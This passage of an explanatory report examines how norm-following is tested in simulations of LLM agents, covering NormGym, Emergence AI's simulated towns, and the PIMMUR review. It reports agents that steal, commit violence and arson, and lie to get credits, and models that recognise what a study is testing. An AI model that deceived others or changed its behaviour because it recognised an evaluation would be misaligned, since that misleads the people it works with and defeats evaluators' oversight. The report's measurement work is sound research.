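| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the rule | 90.7% |
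| People, best performance on each rule | 88.0% |

The human figure overstates typical human performance because it counts only the best performance on each rule. The two results for GPT-5.6 Sol are more informative because they show that it could usually follow a rule it knew, so most of its failures came from not working the rule out.

The stronger models improved their guesses quickly over about the first 50 steps and then made little progress, although they kept breaking the rule and receiving penalties. They learned most from their own violations, less from those of others, and almost nothing from watching agents comply. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol guessed that agents had to keep their distance from members of other groups. It saw other agents make 173 moves that broke this imagined rule without penalty, but revised its guess only when it received a penalty itself.

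The design may have contributed to this. The newcomer's prompt kept a permanent record of the violations the newcomer had observed, but only the last ten steps of everything else, so it lost most evidence of compliance. Fine-tuning a small model on related rules raised its success rate from 0 to 13.7 percent at best, and the model still learned almost nothing from what others did.

However, the models did not simply copy the other agents. Li and colleagues took eight rules that GPT-5.6 Sol had followed perfectly and gave all the other agents an extra, unenforced habit. GPT-5.6 Sol never mistook the habit for the rule, though it succeeded less often on two of the eight rules.

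In a replacement test, a newcomer's early breaches are therefore part of learning and don't show that the norm is failing. A very well-kept norm may also be hard to pass on, because newcomers rarely see anyone punished. Li and colleagues avoided this problem by including at least one rule-breaking agent in every learning period. If a norm fades as members change, the evaluator can repeat the test and tell the newcomers the rule. If the norm then survives, it faded the first time because the newcomers could not learn it.

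The other agents in NormGym followed scripts and could not abandon the rule, so the results are about how newcomers learn. If the other agents were also learning, the newcomers' mistakes could change the norm itself.

### Emergence AI's 15-day towns

*Emergence World* describes a much longer and less controlled experiment by the company Emergence AI, in which five simulated towns each began with ten agents and were due to run for 15 days. The agents could talk, trade, publish, vote on laws and create new tools, and they needed to earn credits to avoid running out of energy and dying. Explicit rules prohibited theft, violence, arson and deception, but the software allowed agents to break them. Four towns each ran on a different model, and the fifth mixed all four models.

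| Town | Agents alive at the end | Recorded crimes | What happened to the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | No crimes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | Still rising at the cut-off |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 | Levelled off when seven agents died |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 183 | Stopped after about four days, when the town collapsed |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 2 | Stopped when all the agents had died, within seven days |

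Emergence AI repeated each condition "several times" and reports that each town's general behaviour was consistent, but it doesn't give the number of runs or the range of results. Its figures come from one representative run per town. Even if five Grok towns had all collapsed, this would show only that at least 55 percent of such towns collapse. The company's paper, *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026), makes no statistical claims about how the models rank. Its breakdown for the mixed town also adds up to 237 violations instead of 352, so the exact totals are uncertain.

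#### What the cut-off hid

A running total of crimes keeps rising even if the town commits the same number every day, so the rising total in the Gemini town on day 15 does not by itself show that things would probably have got worse, as Gizmodo inferred. Akkil and colleagues describe the increase as nearly linear, which would mean a steady rate of about 46 crimes a day. The agents may therefore have settled into a stable pattern of frequent crime. However, Emergence AI's own report mentions repeated escalation late in the run. Daily counts would help decide between these descriptions, but only a longer run could show whether crime would later have risen, fallen or destroyed the town.

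A flat line can also be misleading, as the mixed town shows. Crime there may have stopped because few offenders were left, though Akkil and colleagues suggest that the agents may have developed some restraint. Two of the ten agents, Flora and Mira, committed 216 of the 237 violations in the paper's breakdown, and Mira later cast the deciding vote for its own removal. Crimes per surviving agent per day would be a better measure than the town's total.

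An evaluator who stopped the Grok town's run after two days would have missed its collapse and might have reported a fairly peaceful society. According to alphai.cz (2026), a blog that describes the company's graph, crime there was low for two days and rose sharply on the third, and the town collapsed on the fourth.

#### What the crime count missed

The Claude town had no recorded crimes but the most confirmed deception. Akkil and colleagues found 18 cases in which its agents asked others for credits and falsely claimed to have none, compared with seven in the mixed town, four in Grok's and three in Gemini's. Whether the Claude agents followed the rules therefore depends on whether the evaluator counts lying, which the rules prohibited, as well as violent and property crimes.

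Counting lies also required checking the records. A language model flagged 28 possible deceptions in the mixed town, but only 12 were confirmed. Some of the others were true reports of thefts and fires.

Emergence AI also reports that Claude agents adopted coercive tactics in the mixed town and suggests that a safe agent can learn unsafe norms from others. The paper's evidence for this is thin, because the two Claude agents committed three violations in 8,168 actions, all by one agent, Kade. The change was larger for Grok agents, whose violation rate was 4.6 percent in their own town and 0.4 percent in the mixed one. Both comparisons rest on a single mixed town, and the agents' roles and circumstances differed between towns, as did which models were present.

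Akkil and colleagues note that the platform can also stage shocks, such as a rogue agent or a sudden shortage. Their study varied only the models, so it doesn't show how any of the towns would have responded to such a shock.

### Agents that recognise the experiment

A disturbance test can mislead if the agents recognise it and behave as they think the researcher or the theory expects. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025, revised September 2026) reviews 576 simulations from 350 papers and examines how common this problem might be. Six recent models read the simulations' instructions and correctly inferred what was being tested in 65.2 percent of cases. The figure was 84 percent for cooperation games and other strategic games, and 62.5 percent for studies of how norms, institutions and culture emerge.

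An earlier check with older models gave 50.8 percent. *The PIMMUR Principles* interprets the increase as a sign that the problem grows as models become more capable. But the earlier check covered only 39 papers, so a different mix of studies may explain some of the increase.

Recognising a study doesn't necessarily change how a model plays. The best evidence that it can comes from a repeated experiment on friendship among three agents. In the original version, the prompt listed who was friends with whom, and 61 percent of the time the agents formed the patterns that a well-known theory predicts. When they had to infer the relationships from conversation, the figure fell to 34 percent. The new version made the theory harder to recognise, but it also gave the agents less certain information, which could explain part of the fall.

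An evaluator can run the same check with a copy of the model that isn't playing. The evaluator shows it the instructions, including any announcement used as a disturbance, and asks what the study is about. If the copy guesses correctly, a different story or less familiar payoffs may help hide the study's purpose. The evaluator can then compare the agents' behaviour under the original and revised versions.

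The instructions can also produce the behaviour directly. The six models rated 50.6 percent of the prompts as steering agents more than necessary, although their ratings agreed only moderately with those of human judges. One study of fake news prompted agents to show confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits existing beliefs. Removing that instruction reduced the share of agents that believed the news from 56 to 33 percent.

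The prompts in Emergence AI's towns had a similar problem. Emergence AI told agents they could restore their "influence" by punching or intimidating others, while warning them that violence was a crime. It also told the conflict mediator agent to use physical confrontations. All five towns had these instructions, so the prompts alone can't explain why the Gemini town recorded 683 crimes and the Claude town none. But they may have raised the number of crimes in the other towns, and the experiment had no version without them for comparison.
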